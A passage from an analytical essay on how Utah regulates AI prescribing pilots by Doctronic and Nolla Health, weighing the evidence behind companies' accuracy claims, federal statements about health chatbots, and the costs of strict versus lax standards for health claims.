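State officials don't seem to have taken the figure at face value. They had clinicians review the drug list, removed several drugs, and required a physician to approve every renewal for the first 250 patients. The agreement disclaims any endorsement and bars Doctronic from mentioning it in advertising without written permission. In May, officials acknowledged in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that nobody could yet describe the safety and effectiveness of AI renewals with confidence, partly because the patients who choose the service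 may differ from those who don't.

Access to care seems to have persuaded officials more. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and another that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their medication. Officials used a similar argument for a later pilot with Legion Health, noting that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioral health care (Utah Department of Commerce).

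In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), state officials also said the model could "ultimately improve care outcomes." About three months later, the state wrote on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. It also reported no serious safety incidents and said outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit.

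On April 20, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused. They replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. Carney and Tipton, writing for the American College of Physicians, asked the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence of their safety and effectiveness.

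The board's pressure seems to have had some effect. In May the office proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and adding screening questions for blood thinners. It also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company wrote that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. Doctronic was thus refusing to accept a provider's liability to patients while telling regulators that its system's decisions were comparable to a provider's.

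After five months, the state published results for renewals. Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. The reviewing clinicians agreed with its recommendations in most cases (TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). These results are far more relevant than the urgent-care study, but a physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may be inclined to accept it, and agreement doesn't show that patients did well. The state could avoid the first problem by having physicians decide on a random sample of requests before they see the AI's recommendations.

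In October Utah went further and let Nolla Health's app issue first prescriptions for acne. The app can prescribe only topical drugs, and only to adults without severe acne. Nolla says licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The table compares the two pilots' review stages, and Nolla's stages come from the company's account in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

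| | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla Health, first acne prescriptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians approve every prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physicians review every prescription afterward | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients |
| Physicians review a sample | 5–10% each month | 10% each month |
| Condition for moving on | Agreement and other measures, with no numerical pass mark | 95% agreement, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval |

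Nolla's conditions are clearer, and other states could copy them. But its 95% target is below the 96% that the company already reports, so a system that performs as advertised should pass. The safety condition is also weaker than it sounds, because even if 500 patients have no serious adverse event, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%, by the 3/*n* rule used earlier for severe errors. The real rate is probably far lower for acne creams, but the same condition would give little reassurance about blood thinners.

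Federal law may also apply. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needed FDA review before the pilot began.

Federal officials have made broader claims for AI than either company. On September 29, 2026, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country." The same day, the White House launched its own chatbot, America.gov, promising answers only from official government sources, which for health include agencies that Kennedy runs. Céline Gounder, a physician and CBS News correspondent, asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found it got some right and others wrong (Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's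 AI chatbot, on health questions*).

Thirty-seven questions chosen by one doctor can't measure a chatbot's error rate, but they are enough to undermine a claim as sweeping as Kennedy's. The government can also change its chatbot at any time, so a test of its health answers may quickly go out of date. Within about two days of the launch, the chatbot had stopped answering certain political questions after contradicting President Trump on the 2020 election, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

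There is no good evidence that remarks like Kennedy's have changed a rule. They may reflect a policy officials already favored. Utah lawmakers created the state's AI office in 2024 to test AI under relaxed rules, so the office might well have approved a pilot like Doctronic's without the 99% figure. Minutes, internal drafts or a comparison with states that turned down similar proposals would help show how much a company's claims influence these decisions.

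### Developers that release a system

Developers could mislead themselves with inflated claims. A team that has announced a system "four times more accurate than doctors" may be embarrassed to delay the product over a safety problem, and managers may treat a benchmark score as proof that the product is ready. A developer could also use an unproven benefit to argue that patients will die if the product is delayed.

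Few public cases show inflated claims distorting safety or deployment decisions. The closest is Doctronic, which used its urgent-care study to justify moving into prescription renewals and argued that routine refills deserve lighter regulation. Pavelle has also argued from lives lost, telling Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that missed medication "causes" 125,000 preventable deaths a year. The state's memorandum says only that researchers have associated it with about that many. People who stop taking their medication may be sicker or poorer to begin with, and many stop because of side effects or cost, which an easier refill wouldn't change. But Doctronic made both arguments in pitching to regulators and the press, and neither shows how the company made its own release decision.

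Some evidence suggests that inflated claims haven't distorted deployment decisions. Microsoft described its diagnostic system as a research demonstration despite the fourfold claim, and Google had a physician watch every AMIE chat in its clinic study. Both companies made their announcements before they had a finished product. OpenAI includes health scores in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, but that doesn't show the scores affected the release.

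OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT Health is harder to judge. OpenAI may have known that the tool rated many emergencies as less urgent than they were and considered it useful anyway, or its own benchmarks may have failed to reveal the problem. Nelson's parents have asked the court to halt the rollout, and their lawyers may obtain internal documents that show which happened. Companies could make this clear themselves by publishing, before each release, the health results that would make them delay it.

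### The cost of silence

Strict standards can also do harm by keeping true claims from people who would benefit. The breakfast cereal market provides good evidence of this. US regulators had long kept food companies from making disease claims, but in 1984 Kellogg began advertising, with the National Cancer Institute's support, that a high-fiber diet might reduce the risk of some cancers. *Information, Advertising and Health Choices* (Ippolito and Mathios, 1990) found that people then ate more high-fiber cereal and companies developed new ones. Public information about fiber had existed for years with much less effect. The study compared behavior before and after the campaign, which is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but the change was hard to explain otherwise.

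In 2000, two large randomized trials found that more fiber didn't stop growths that can lead to colon cancer from coming back, though observational studies still link fiber to lower cancer risk. The advertisements changed behavior, probably in a healthy direction, but nobody could be sure that the specific benefit advertised was real.

A product can be useful even when the seller's figure is too high. At a public hospital in Cleveland, researchers randomly assigned emergency patients to usual care or to care that included alerts from Epic's sepsis model, with a pharmacist also notified. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in the alert group and 3.0 hours in the usual-care group. The trial was small and at one hospital, but a hospital that rejected the model because of its poor AUC might have missed a benefit.

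There is less evidence that patients are missing out on benefits from medical AI itself. Utah's office has heard that patients like getting help at any hour and in several languages, and the state says waits for a new-patient appointment can last weeks or months. Nolla offers acne treatment from $4.99 a month without an office visit. These advantages are plausible, and people without a doctor could gain the most, but neither the state nor the companies have yet shown that patients stay healthier.

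The harm a strict rule does also depends on what it delays. The FTC's substantiation rule delays only the claim, so Larch's maker can still sell Larch while it collects evidence. This hurts people who would have signed up only because of the claim. Device review delays the product itself, so it does more harm when the product is good.

Suppose Larch's maker has a renewal service and could spend six months testing it before advertising that it keeps people out of the hospital. The advertisement would attract 100,000 extra users in that time. If the service works, 5 in every 1,000 of them avoid a hospital stay, so waiting costs 500 stays. If it is unsafe, 10 in every 1,000 have an extra stay, so advertising early causes 1,000. With a probability *p* that the service works, advertising early is better only if

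500*p* > 1,000(1 − *p*), or *p* > 2/3

A company with good early evidence might honestly believe that its chances are better than that. But a false claim may last much longer than six months, because patients can't easily tell that it is false. If it attracted users at the same rate for two years before anyone noticed, it would cause 4,000 extra stays, and the company would need to be about 89% sure. The calculation favors early claims when mistakes are mild and quick to spot, as with an acne cream, and testing first when they are serious and hard to detect, as with a blood thinner.
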